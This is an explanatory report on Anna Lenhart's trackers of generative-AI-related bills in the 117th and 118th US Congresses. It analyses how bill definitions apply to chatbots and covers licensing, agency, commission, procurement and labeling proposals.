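# Anna Lenhart's Trackers of Generative AI Bills in the 118th US Congress

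## How Lenhart compiled the lists and decided which bills covered generative AI

In April 2023 Anna Lenhart, a policy fellow at George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics (IDDP), started a public list of bills from the 117th US Congress (2021 and 2022) relevant to generative AI. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or the image generator DALL-E, that creates new text, images, audio or video from patterns in existing content. In August 2023 she started a second list for the 118th Congress, which sat from 3 January 2023 to 3 January 2025. She introduced each list in a short article for Tech Policy Press, an online publication about technology and democracy.

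Nearly all the bills on the earlier list predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Their sponsors were concerned with social media feeds, targeted advertising, children's apps, and software that screens job applicants. Lenhart wanted to know which of these bills would also have applied to chatbots. The answer usually depends on a definition near the top of the bill, so much of her work consisted of reading definitions.

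### From IBM to Congress to IDDP

Lenhart had helped write a few bills before she compiled the lists. She worked at IBM as a data scientist on automated decision systems for federal agencies, and led AI ethics work in the company's federal consulting division, according to the Federation of American Scientists' profile *Anna Lenhart*. She told Justin Hendrix in *An Exit Interview with a Hill Staffer* (2023) that the job persuaded her the field needed laws. She joined the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook through a fellowship from TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. She then spent the 117th Congress as technology aide to Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. After joining IDDP, she also served as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

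A member of Congress introduces a bill in the House (where its number begins with H.R.) or the Senate (S.), and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee may hold hearings and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. In the Senate, new regulation usually needs votes from 60 of the 100 senators. Lenhart told Hendrix this is one reason technology bills stall while some tax and spending measures pass with 50.

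When a Congress ends, every bill that has not become law lapses. A sponsor who still wants it passed has to file it again in the next Congress, under a new number and often with new wording. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would require online services to protect minors from specified harms, is a typical case. According to *Kids' Privacy and Safety Redux*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, a Senate committee approved KOSA in 2022, but the bill never got a floor vote and lapsed when the 117th Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, and BillTrack50, a legislative database, lists that version as dead on 3 January 2025.

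### A reply to the press

The first list began as a rebuttal to a *New York Times* article of 3 March 2023 by Cecilia Kang and Adam Satariano on how little lawmakers understood AI. They wrote that nobody had proposed a bill "to protect individuals or thwart the development of A.I.'s potentially dangerous aspects". Lenhart quoted the line in *Federal AI Legislation* (2023), her June analysis of the 117th Congress, and objected that it left out a wide range of proposals on data processing.

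Taken literally, the sentence was wrong. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022, for example, would have required companies to assess the effects of automated systems used in decisions about jobs, housing or health care, both before and after deployment. But Kang and Satariano then acknowledged earlier bills on uses such as facial recognition and reported that these had "withered", in a passage reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Befuddled Congress struggles to understand let alone regulate AI* (2023). That was also a fair point, since every bill in Lenhart's analysis had lapsed by March 2023. Lenhart showed that Congress had text to work from, not that it had acted, and she was open about the difference. In her first Tech Policy Press article, *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI* (21 April 2023), she wrote of the "very real political challenges"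 of getting such bills to the president.

Lenhart had circulated the list as a Google Doc on 12 April, with help from two former TechCongress fellows, B Cavello and Eleanor Tursman. Current and former congressional staff then added to it, and the April roundup invited readers to do the same. The finished analysis, the 117th report, came out on 14 June. Lenhart first circulated the 118th tracker, her list for the new Congress, on 3 August and introduced it in a second *Roundup of Federal Legislative Proposals that Pertain to Generative AI* (9 August 2023). The tracker's public copy, *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)* (2023), is an export dated 24 October.

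It is unclear whether the tracker was updated after the October 2023 export. In *Welcome to Session 2 of the 118th US Congress* (2024), a review published on 3 January, Lenhart promised that her team would maintain it until the end of the Congress. The review describes trends across "nearly every bill on the tracker" and discusses S.3312, a Senate bill on high-impact AI systems. The law firm Steptoe dates that bill to 15 November 2023, so the live document may well have grown after the export. No later public version has turned up, and the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' page *Federal AI Legislation* (2023) still refers readers to the October copy. A profile on The Org, a weak source, dates Lenhart's leave for the White House to 2024, which would be consistent with updates stopping, though nothing connects the two. The public copy ends more than fourteen months before the 118th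 Congress did.

### What she let in and left out

Lenhart limited her report on the 117th Congress to federal bills that addressed five kinds of risk: opacity and market power, discrimination, disclosure of personal information, manipulation, and harmful content. She left out bills on intellectual property, the semiconductor supply chain, media literacy, financial services, the workforce, and national security. In her tracker for the 118th Congress, she kept all of these exclusions except national security, which allowed her to include defense and intelligence bills. She also left out privacy bills that covered a single sector, such as health or education.

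Lenhart applied these boundaries loosely. S.3050, for example, includes a report on AI in financial services. Three other entries are policy frameworks or staff papers with no bill attached. A bill on alternatives to animal testing is listed because it names AI as a possible method. Readers can therefore infer from a listing only that a proposal has some connection with AI, and they have to read the annotation to learn more.

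The two documents also differ in how they sort the bills:

| 117th report (June 2023) | 118th tracker (October 2023) |
|---|---|
| Creation of New Agencies | Creation of New Agencies (and Licensing Regimes) |
| – | Councils, Commissions, Reports and Task Forces |
| Risk Assessment & Transparency | Risk Assessment & Transparency |
| Data Protection | Data Protection |
| Product Design Considerations | Product Design Considerations (and Bright Line Restrictions) |
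| – | AI for the Public Benefit |
| Competition in Digital Markets | Competition in Digital Markets |
| – | Government Procurement of AI |

The tracker ends with short passages on the annual defense bill and state policy. Lenhart widened two of the old headings because members of Congress had begun to propose licensing and bright lines. Under licensing, a company needs government permission to operate; the Warren–Graham bill is the main example. Bright lines are uses of AI that are banned regardless of what a risk assessment finds. Government procurement has a separate heading, but Lenhart noted that the previous Congress had also produced a few procurement proposals, which she had grouped under risk assessment and transparency.

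Under most headings, Lenhart separated reintroductions from bills new to the 118th Congress. A new bill gets a box with its number, sponsors, a short summary and long quotations of the operative text, with her comments in between, some in square brackets. Many boxes end with a note headed "Relation to previous work". In the note on the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared computing power and data, she traces the idea to a task force Congress set up through the defense act for fiscal 2021, and to the plan the task force delivered in January 2023. She added these notes because, as she put it in the August roundup, Congress was not "starting from scratch".

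The tracker covers its fifteen reintroduced bills in much less detail. For ten of them, Lenhart writes that the new text has "no major changes related to generative AI". Readers who want to know what those ten would do have to consult the report on the 117th Congress, where most of them have full entries.

### Does the definition cover a chatbot?

Bills that regulate technology companies normally define a "covered platform" or "covered entity" and apply only to companies or products that fit the definition. Lenhart described working out which of these definitions include generative AI as a primary part of her analysis. She distinguished social networks that contain generative AI from stand-alone tools such as ChatGPT or Midjourney. A social network that carries AI-generated posts or builds a chatbot into its app is still a social network, so bills about social networks apply to it. A stand-alone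 tool is harder to classify because it creates material that people then post elsewhere, and does not itself distribute one user's content to another.

Section 230 made it harder for Lenhart to decide which bills covered generative AI, because many bills borrow its phrase "interactive computer service" to say who must comply. The 1996 provision protects these services from most liability for content that somebody else supplied. If a user posts a libel on a forum, for example, the victim can generally sue the user but not the forum. In 2023 it was an open question whether a chatbot company gets the same protection for text its own model generated, and legal scholars had begun to argue over it. A court ruling on that question could change which companies a transparency bill covers, even if the bill has nothing to do with liability.

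She dealt with this by writing some entries twice. For the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022, she first assumed that a generative AI tool is not an interactive computer service. Large social media companies would then have to assess the risks of their own services, including false material that AI tools produce at scale, but a chatbot company would have no duties under the bill. She then assumed that a generative AI tool is an interactive computer service. In that case, the chatbot company could have to publish transparency reports, run a complaint system, give researchers access and undergo independent audits, depending on its size.

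Lenhart did not assume that covering generative AI would always benefit the public. She thought the PRO-SPEECH Act, a Republican bill against blocking lawful content, would probably cover chatbots as a kind of search engine, in which case developers might have had to reconsider which prompts they refuse. A requirement to report how many posts were removed, by contrast, means little for a product that hosts no posts. In the August roundup, she suggested broad legal duties, with an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission writing rules to fit each kind of service. She added that this would require courts friendly to agency rulemaking, and that the Supreme Court at the time was not.

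### The Kids Online Safety Act, version by version

Lenhart quoted the 2022 version of KOSA, which defines the services it covers by listing social media services, social networks, video games, messaging applications, video streaming and educational services, and then adding "an online platform that connects to the internet". Minors must also use the service or be reasonably likely to. ChatGPT does not fit comfortably under any of the specific items, but it is online and children use it for schoolwork, so she concluded that the final phrase would likely cover most generative AI tools. Their makers would have owed minors a duty of care, which means taking reasonable measures in design and operation to prevent harms such as the promotion of self-harm. They would also have had to offer parental controls and submit to outside audits.

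By August 2023 Lenhart had reached the opposite view of the new bill. The Senate Commerce Committee had amended it on 27 July, and she wrote that "an online platform that connects to the internet" had been removed from the definition. An online platform now seemed to mean only a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user generated content". ChatGPT users converse with software rather than in a forum, so the bill likely no longer covered ChatGPT.

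Lenhart's conclusion about chatbots looks right, but her account of how the bill changed looks wrong. U.S. Congress' *Kids Online Safety Act* (2023), as printed in December 2023, shows the May text struck out, followed by the committee's replacement, which still contains the words "connects to the internet". The "community forum" definition was already in the version introduced on 2 May, which Lenhart had described as similar to the 2022 bill. The committee mostly rearranged the text. It moved social media services and social networks into the definition of an online platform, as examples, and listed virtual reality environments beside them. The bill had therefore probably stopped covering stand-alone chatbots by 2 May, twelve weeks before the markup to which she attributed the change.

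The July wording of the bill lists messaging applications as covered but does not define them, so a lawyer could try to argue that a chatbot is one. It also applies the duty of care to any "product, service, or feature" of a covered platform that the platform knows minors use. A chatbot inside a social network would therefore fall under the duty, while the same chatbot on its own website probably would not.

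Later drafts did not close that gap. The "community forum" wording appears again in Senate texts in the Congressional Record (2024) and the Congressional Record (2025). On 29 June 2026 the House passed H.R. 7757, a package that includes its own version of KOSA. In that version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a covered platform must let users find and follow one another, and its primary purpose must be sharing user-generated content. That excludes an ordinary chatbot even more clearly. The rival Senate bill, S. 1748, has a wider definition that includes games, messaging and video streaming, and it keeps the duty of care that the House left out. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026. In the same session, LaCasse reports in *US Senate Commerce approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, the committee advanced several separate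 bills on children and AI. Those bills would have been less necessary if KOSA plainly covered chatbots.

### Two more definitions in dispute

The Digital Platform Commission Act would create a new federal agency to oversee digital platforms. The 2022 version defines a digital platform as an online service that acts as an intermediary, facilitating interactions between users, and between users and either outside sellers or the service itself, where the service offers its own goods and services. When Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch reintroduced the bill on 18 May 2023, they added "including content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" to the part about the service's own goods and services.

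The August roundup lists this change to the definition among those that seemed to respond to generative AI's popularity. In the tracker, Lenhart doubted that it made much difference. The definition still read to her as aimed at services that connect people, and one person using a chatbot might fall outside it. The grammar supports her doubt on one reading. If "and" means that a service must do both things, the definition doesn't cover ChatGPT, which does not put users in touch with each other. If the two items are alternatives, the new words describe ChatGPT rather well, because a user interacts with the service about content that it generates.

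Others at the time read the bill more broadly. Nextgov's *Senators Introduce Bill to Create Digital and AI Oversight Agency* (2023) presents the new definition as an expansion meant to account for AI products. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), pointed to a companion change that includes algorithmically generated content in the term "algorithmic process", and the summary from the Office of Senator Michael Bennet has the same definition. Lenhart had described her readings in the 117th report as her best understanding of congressional intent. By that standard, the sponsors' purpose matters a good deal, and it supports treating generative AI as covered. Her doubt is better read as a warning about the drafting, because a company that wanted to escape the agency could have argued that the bill didn't cover it. The bill lapsed, so no court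 had to settle the question.

The LISTOS Act's definition might instead cover more than its sponsors intended. The bill would make large platforms report whether they moderate content as well in other languages as in English. It covers services that let people "create, share, view, or search for and access user-generated or third party content" and that had at least 10 million monthly US users in three or more of the past twelve months. Lenhart thought the sponsors meant social media and similar services. But a language model learns from text that other people wrote, and she could imagine a court deciding that someone who prompts the model gets "access" to that text. She advised the sponsors to clarify the word. A chatbot that searches the web and returns links would raise the question more directly, because the definition names online search engines.

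Lenhart wanted chatbots to be covered by a similar bill, since language models work best in English. But the reports this bill calls for, on the number and language skills of human moderators, suit a social network. A chatbot's developers make comparable choices through the training data, the other models they combine with the main one, and later tuning for particular uses. Lenhart therefore concluded that chatbots would need a bill with a different structure.

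### Beside other trackers, and where hers falls short

Several organizations tracked AI bills in the same Congress. The law firm Mintz (2023) started from more than 100 bills that mention "artificial intelligence", kept those mainly about AI regulation or with significant AI programs, and sorted them into nine categories. Its table, *AI Legislation*, has columns for sponsor, date, comparable bill and latest update. The think tank American Action Forum updates its *AI Legislation Tracker* every two weeks. The tracker groups bills into five categories by intent and includes notes on enforcement and funding. Steptoe's *AI Legislative Tracker* also covers the states and gives an estimated chance of enactment for each bill. Steptoe was still updating its federal tracker in May 2026.

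Any of these was more useful than Lenhart's document for checking where a bill stood, since hers has no status column or forecasts. The advantage of hers is that it includes bills that a search for "artificial intelligence" tends to miss. For example, Mintz's selection rule would probably exclude KOSA, a bill about children online, but it may have been among the most consequential bills in Congress for a chatbot company in 2022. None of the three is advertised as having a running commentary on definitions like Lenhart's.

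Lenhart said that her commentary was her own opinion and reflected her best understanding of the bills, which no court had interpreted. She warned in the tracker that she was probably missing proposals, or running behind while she waited for texts and amendments, and she asked readers to send what she lacked. The 117th report includes the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act but does not mention that she had worked on it while in Trahan's office, although she had said so publicly in the Hendrix interview. The tracker also calls Senator Lujan "Rep. Lujan" and lists Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as a Republican from Maine. The 117th report lists David Cicilline of Rhode Island, for whom Lenhart had once worked, as being from New Jersey.

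## Bills on licensing, new agencies, commissions and government purchasing

Members of the 118th Congress disagreed about who should enforce rules for AI. Some wanted a new agency with the power to license companies, and some wanted a commission of experts to advise first. Others preferred to work through existing departments or to use the government's power as a buyer of software.

### How the Warren–Graham license would have worked

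Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act (S.2597) on 27 July 2023. Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* calls it the first bill to outline a license for dominant technology firms. The bill would have amended the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust law, to create a federal commission for digital platforms, based on the official title in U.S. Congress' *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023). The commission would have shared enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, according to Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023).

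A week later Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, examined how the 158-page bill would apply to chatbots. Only a "dominant platform" would need a license. A service counts as a platform if it lets people post or interact with content, supports trade between outside buyers and sellers, or allows "searches or queries that access or display a large volume of information". Lenhart thought the wording about queries would likely cover generative AI tools.

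A platform also has to meet size thresholds, which Techdirt's *Senators Warren & Graham Want To Create New Online Speech Police Commission* gives as roughly 50 million US users or 100,000 business users, together with a market value or revenue above $550 billion. Google and Microsoft were well above the financial threshold in 2023. Investors then valued OpenAI at tens of billions of dollars, so the license requirement, the part of the bill that attracted the most attention, would not have applied to ChatGPT, however many people used it.

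A platform would have to get a license when it became dominant. Every year its chief executive, chief financial officer and chief information officer would jointly certify that it was following the bill's rules on competition, transparency, data protection and national security. The licensing office could revoke the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that had harmed people and that the company had not acted to fix. A company that lost its license could no longer operate in the United States.

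Lenhart's tracker places the bill's Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms in Title IV, but her article places it in Title VI. The section numbers show that the article is right, since license revocation is in section 2603, while section 2412, in Title IV, contains the privacy rules.

The executives would have to certify compliance with many requirements. Dominant platforms would have to notify users of content moderation decisions and hear appeals, which for a chatbot, Lenhart suggested, could mean telling people when it blocks a prompt. The commission could stop Google from giving apps built on its own language model a speed advantage on Android phones, or from selling access to the model only as part of a suite of cloud services. A ban on conflicts of interest might force Amazon, Google and Microsoft to spin off their cloud businesses. Lenhart considered it a gap that companies would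 not have to publish details of their training data or open their systems to outside researchers, although the commission's own staff would have sweeping access.

Title IV has no size threshold, so smaller companies would still have had to obey it. For most chatbot companies in 2023, it would have mattered far more than the license. It forbids covered entities from designing services in a way that causes or is likely to cause discrimination or physical, economic, psychological, relational or reputational injury. It also requires them to mitigate heightened risks of harm from material on their platforms. Lenhart read these duties as implying the kind of risk assessment that many AI policy advocates want, though the bill does not explicitly require one.

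Lenhart was less sure that the bill would cover nonprofits, which publish some open-source models. The bill defines covered entities partly by reference to companies the FTC already regulates, and the FTC lacks full authority over nonprofits. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the main privacy bill of the previous Congress, avoided this problem by naming nonprofits. She advised paying close attention to this wording while business models for generative AI were still taking shape.

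### Free speech, China and the case for an agency

Most of the public criticism concerned social media. Techdirt, a blog that opposes much internet regulation, objected that a license gives the government leverage over businesses whose main activity is speech. American law allows licenses for broadcasters because only one station can use a frequency in a given place, a limit that doesn't apply to websites. Techdirt also thought the duty to avoid psychological injury would push companies to delete lawful but upsetting material, since nobody could tell in advance what would count as a violation. It considered the moderation rules unworkable because they would require a search engine to notify spammers when it demoted their pages. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the proposed agency "the federal speech police".

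Techdirt overstated how easily a company could lose its license. It quotes the ground for revocation as "engaged in… egregious… misconduct", which omits words including "repeated" and "illegal". A president who merely disliked a platform would have had to show a pattern of lawbreaking. But the bill would have made much conduct illegal, including breaches of the vaguely worded duty of care, so the complaint about vagueness also applies to the license. It is harder to say how far any of this applies to chatbots, because in 2023 courts had barely begun to consider whether a model's output is protected speech.

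Technology Liberation Front's *America Does Not Need a Digital Consumer Protection Commission* (2023), a reply to an op-ed by the two senators, argued on economic grounds that licensing would stall American AI and give ground to China. That argument applies poorly to the bill, because only very large companies needed the license. A new AI company could have entered the market without one, although it would have faced the costs of Title IV.

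Warren and Graham joined Michael Bennet and Peter Welch, the sponsors of the Digital Platform Commission Act, in arguing for a new agency in a letter to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer dated 23 January 2024. They argued that fifteen years of piecemeal rules had failed to restrain social media companies, which now stood to gain from AI, and that splitting oversight among several agencies would leave gaps that very rich companies could exploit. They wrote that Congress had created specialized bodies for earlier risky industries: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1906, the Federal Communications Commission in 1934 and the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958.

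These precedents support a regulator for online platforms better than a regulator for AI, because each of the three agencies oversees one sector and has experts in it. Hospitals, airlines and landlords all use AI, and an agency responsible for all these uses would need experts in medicine, aircraft and housing.

The Warren–Graham bill had eight endorsing organizations and a sponsor from each party, but it did not advance. Congress Docket's page tracking the bill, *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023), lists the last action as its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

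### Licensing by size or by risk

In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a different test for which companies would need a license. Their framework, a short outline from Blumenthal's office, would have applied to companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. OpenAI, which made GPT-4, was too small for the Warren–Graham license. Under the framework, an independent body would license companies on condition that they ran programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of serious failures.

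Lenhart had described the trade-off between licensing by risk and licensing by size a month earlier. Many supporters of licensing prefer to go by risk, because a size threshold would miss a small company selling a dangerous hiring tool. The usual objection to licensing is that it keeps new companies out and protects incumbents. Warren and Graham avoided that by licensing only companies that were already dominant. Lenhart gave them credit for this, but wrote that the absence of any risk classification "makes my eyebrows furrow".

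"I have not decided where I come down on licensing," Lenhart wrote. As someone with health problems, she was glad that regulators approve drugs and medical devices before they go on sale. But she argued that an online platform has endless uses across many sectors and keeps changing after release, so an agency would need expertise from across the government and would have to keep reassessing the risks. She was still undecided after reading the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. In WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), she called the framework refreshing but asked how one body could know enough to oversee self-driving cars, health care and housing. "That's where I get a bit stuck on the licensing regime idea," she said.

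Her doubt applies much more to the second half of the framework, which covers high-risk uses such as facial recognition, than to the first, which covers general-purpose models. High-risk uses raise different questions in each sector. Testing whether a general-purpose model can help with a cyberattack takes a narrower set of skills, which one office could plausibly have. Deciding which models to test is harder. The Center for AI Policy supported the plan, and its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argued that any bill would need specific thresholds, which would have to change as developers learned to get more out of the same computing power.

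The framework did not become law. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a catalogue of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal in September 2024. The framework's sponsors returned to the idea in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938), which would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they take part in a testing program at the Department of Energy. The bill defines those systems by the amount of computation used to train them, and it omits the framework's licensing of high-risk uses.

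### Was pre-market approval missing?

In her January 2024 review, Lenhart said she would watch for bills requiring "pre-market approvals for AI systems", an idea she described as "currently missing from the dialogue in Congress". Her own writing contradicts that description. Introducing licensing under the tracker's first heading, she wrote that recent hearings had revived the idea of an agency to grant "licenses, certificates, and pre-approvals, like an 'FDA for AI.'" In her August article, she wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, a New York University professor, had drawn attention to the idea at a Senate hearing in May. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, also in the tracker, would have made testing before deployment a condition of the license.

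Her remark holds up better if it is narrowed to approval before release. As of January 2024, no general AI bill in the tracker's public copy required an official to clear a system before its release. Under the Warren–Graham bill, a company would get its license after its product had already become dominant. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing developers who maintained a testing program, but they did not clearly require the government to approve each model and had not yet written a bill.

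The Healthy Technology Act (H.R.206), a specialized bill that the tracker files under public benefits, came close to a licensing requirement. It would have let AI prescribe drugs if a state had authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the software. Its sponsor, David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, meant to permit a new use of AI. He reintroduced the bill in January 2025.

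The idea of requiring approval before release soon became more prominent. In the spring of 2024 IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems* relayed a Politico report that Todd Young and Maria Cantwell were planning to require a license for deploying advanced models. The bill they introduced that April, the Future of AI Innovation Act, relied on voluntary standards instead. The IAPP article also mentioned a bipartisan letter calling for federal oversight against catastrophic risks. That letter led to the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024. Under the bill, a Commerce Department office would have reviewed the most capable models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks before deployment. It lapsed about two weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended.

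### Commissions and studies

Other members wanted advice before they chose a regulator. Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced the National AI Commission Act (H.R.4223) on 20 June 2023. It would have created a commission of 20 experts from government, industry, labor and civil society (MeriTalk). The commission would have been bipartisan and sat in the legislative branch (Congress Docket, *National AI Commission Act*, 2023). Lieu argued that members of Congress should be humble about how much they did not know (Office of Representative Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan Bicameral Bill*).

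The commission's assignment was closely related to the dispute over licensing. It would review how agencies divided AI oversight and whether they had the capacity for it, then recommend any new structure needed and consider whether one body could feasibly oversee powerful general-purpose systems. It would also work toward binding rules that sorted AI uses into unacceptable, high or limited, and minimal risks, much like the European Union's AI Act.

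Lenhart's entry on H.R.4223 describes the bill without judging it, but her comment to WIRED that September suggests impatience. She was pleased that Blumenthal and Hawley had not waited for "a commission that's going to spend two years" consulting experts only to arrive at the same list. H.R.4223 never advanced past its referral to the House Science Committee. In February 2024 House leaders set up a bipartisan task force with Lieu as co-chair, which gave the House a study led by its own members. *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Lieu's office, describes a later proposal that would instead increase penalties for AI-enabled fraud, help victims of deepfakes and support whistleblowers.

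The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R.4704, S.2399) would have directed the federal official in charge of public health preparedness to assess whether AI, including open-source and large language models, could help someone develop new pathogens or biological or chemical weapons, on purpose or by accident. Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd led the Senate version and paired it with a second bill, S.2346, that would have required the health department to write a strategy for responding to such threats.

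Lenhart worried about the growing number of assignments for agencies. She wrote that members of Congress should take care "not to ask underfunded and understaffed agencies" to do work already underway or complete, and she saw overlap with two AI laws that Congress had passed through defense acts. Another bill in the tracker, the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (H.R.3369), raises the same problem. It would have ordered a Commerce Department office to study how to hold AI systems accountable, but that office had already opened a public inquiry on the subject in April 2023, before the bill was introduced.

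She made an exception for long-term dangers, for which a task force or report seemed reasonable. The biosecurity bill fits that exception, because the government knew little about the risk in July 2023. But President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Department of Homeland Security to do a similar study, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department had delivered its report by the time the bill lapsed.

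### Hub and spoke

In the January 2024 review, Lenhart described a way to organize oversight that would address her worry about expertise. A central "hub", either a new agency or an existing one, would handle the tasks common to all AI: setting disclosure rules, developing testing methods and certifying auditors. The "spokes" would be the departments that already oversee schools, housing, transport or medicine, and each would write rules for AI in its own field. For example, the hub could require the maker of a tenant-screening program to test the program and document its data, while the housing department would decide what counts as an unfair refusal.

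The bodies these bills would create ranged in size from a whole new agency to a 25-person Bureau of Technology, which the reintroduced Algorithmic Accountability Act would add to the FTC. The Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S.3312) would have the Commerce Department oversee companies as they certified their own "critical-impact" systems. This is much less demanding than licensing because companies would not need permission in advance.

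On sectoral oversight, the "spokes," Lenhart pointed to a September 2023 report by the Republican staff of the Senate health, education and labor committee, under Bill Cassidy of Louisiana. The staff argued that "a sweeping, one-size-fits-all approach" would fail and stifle innovation, and they discussed medicine, education and the workplace separately. Lenhart also counted small bills on AI for predicting algal blooms, securing the border and making railways safer. Several of these would promote AI in a sector without regulating it, so the number of bills overstates support for sectoral oversight.

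Lenhart's scheme makes the two camps look more compatible than they were. The sponsors of the agency bills wanted a powerful central agency because they distrusted divided oversight, while Cassidy's staff rejected sweeping central rules. A hub that writes common tests but leaves decisions to each department might have satisfied neither camp. S.3312 still got further than the licensing bills. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July 2024, but it lapsed without a floor vote.

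### Buying as a form of regulation

The federal government can also set safety standards as a customer. If it refuses to buy AI that lacks proper testing and documentation, companies that want its business have to test and document their AI, and they may then sell the same tested product to everyone else. Congress can set such purchasing rules without deciding which private companies to regulate.

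Lenhart traced the idea to the Advancing American AI Act, which became law through the defense act for fiscal 2023. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to write policies on acquiring and using AI that considered privacy, civil rights and security. The AI LEAD Act (S.2293), from Gary Peters and John Cornyn, would have gone further by requiring every agency to appoint a chief AI officer and adopt an AI strategy. Each strategy would have had to explain how the agency would make sure the AI it bought protected people's rights and safety. The officers would have sat on a council to share practices and coordinate purchasing.

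The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (S.3205), from Mark Warner and Jerry Moran, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, help write standards. A supplier "must attest to meet" these standards before an agency could buy its product. The bill also provided for draft contract language. Because an attestation is only the supplier's word, the bill's effect would depend on whether agencies checked. Lenhart stressed that the standards had to exist first, and that NIST needed money to write them. The defense act for fiscal 2024 added testing requirements for the military's AI.

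Neither S.2293 nor S.3205 became law, but presidents adopted much of S.2293 without Congress. Biden's October 2023 order required agencies to name chief AI officers and created a council for them. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his budget office kept the officers and the council in guidance it issued that April. S.2293 is unrelated to the AI LEAD Act that Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, a product liability bill with the same name. The budget office also replaced Biden's guidance on buying AI. It could do so without a vote because Congress had never passed Warner and Moran's supplier standards.

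## Bills on AI labels, election deepfakes, banned uses and legal liability

Lenhart's tracker also includes bills that would have applied to AI products wherever people used them, through labels, bans, consent rules or lawsuits. Purchasing rules, by contrast, affect only companies that sell to the government.

### How the AI Labeling Act would have worked

Senators Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, introduced the AI Labeling Act (S.2691) on 27 July 2023. Lenhart called it the first bipartisan bill on labeling the output of generative AI tools.

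U.S. Congress' *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023) would require every picture made by an AI image generator to carry a notice that viewers could easily see and could not avoid. This would apply even if the developer had licensed the generator to another company, such as the maker of a greeting-card app. The metadata, or information stored in the picture's file, would have to identify the picture as AI-generated, name the tool and give the date and time. The disclosure would have to be permanent or hard to remove, as far as technically feasible.

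The developer would also have to forbid the app company, by contract, from removing the labels, obtain a certification that the company and its users would not remove them, and cut off access if it had reason to believe that someone had. The app company would have to take the same three steps with its own users. Lenhart assumed that ordinary terms of service could meet these requirements, which she took as another reason to make such terms readable. Since few people read them, the threat of losing access would probably matter more than the promise. But that threat works only while the developer controls access, and someone who has already downloaded an open model can keep using it regardless of the license terms.

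The bill also covered text, including chatbot replies, but did not require metadata for it. It applied only when AI "materially alters the meaning or significance" that a reasonable person would take from the content. For example, adding a person to a holiday photo would probably require a label, but brightening the photo would not.

S.2691 would not have fined users who removed a label. The FTC would have enforced the duties on developers and licensees. "It puts the onus where it belongs — on companies, not consumers," Schatz said, as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill targets labels and disclosures on AI products* (2023).

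Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, took nearly the opposite approach in the DEEP FAKES Accountability Act, which she first introduced in 2019. Anyone who made a deceptive imitation of a person and meant to put it online would have had to embed a watermark, and knowingly removing the disclosure could be a crime. Software makers had one duty, Lenhart noted. If they expected people to make deepfakes with a product, it had to be able to insert the watermark. The best argument for making developers responsible is that a criminal penalty would do little to stop an anonymous account abroad, even if it might deter a campaign consultant with a reputation to lose.

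### Gaps in the definitions

Representative Ritchie Torres, another New York Democrat, proposed a much shorter rule. U.S. Congress' *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023) (H.R.3831) would require generative AI to attach this line to any output: "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence." Lenhart pointed out that the bill doesn't define generative AI. It also has no exception for trivial output, so a phone that suggests the next word in a text message might need the disclaimer. Both H.R.3831 and S.2691 place the labeling duty on the AI system itself. Because software cannot obey a law, the FTC would have had to decide whether the developer, the app company or somebody else was responsible for a missing label.

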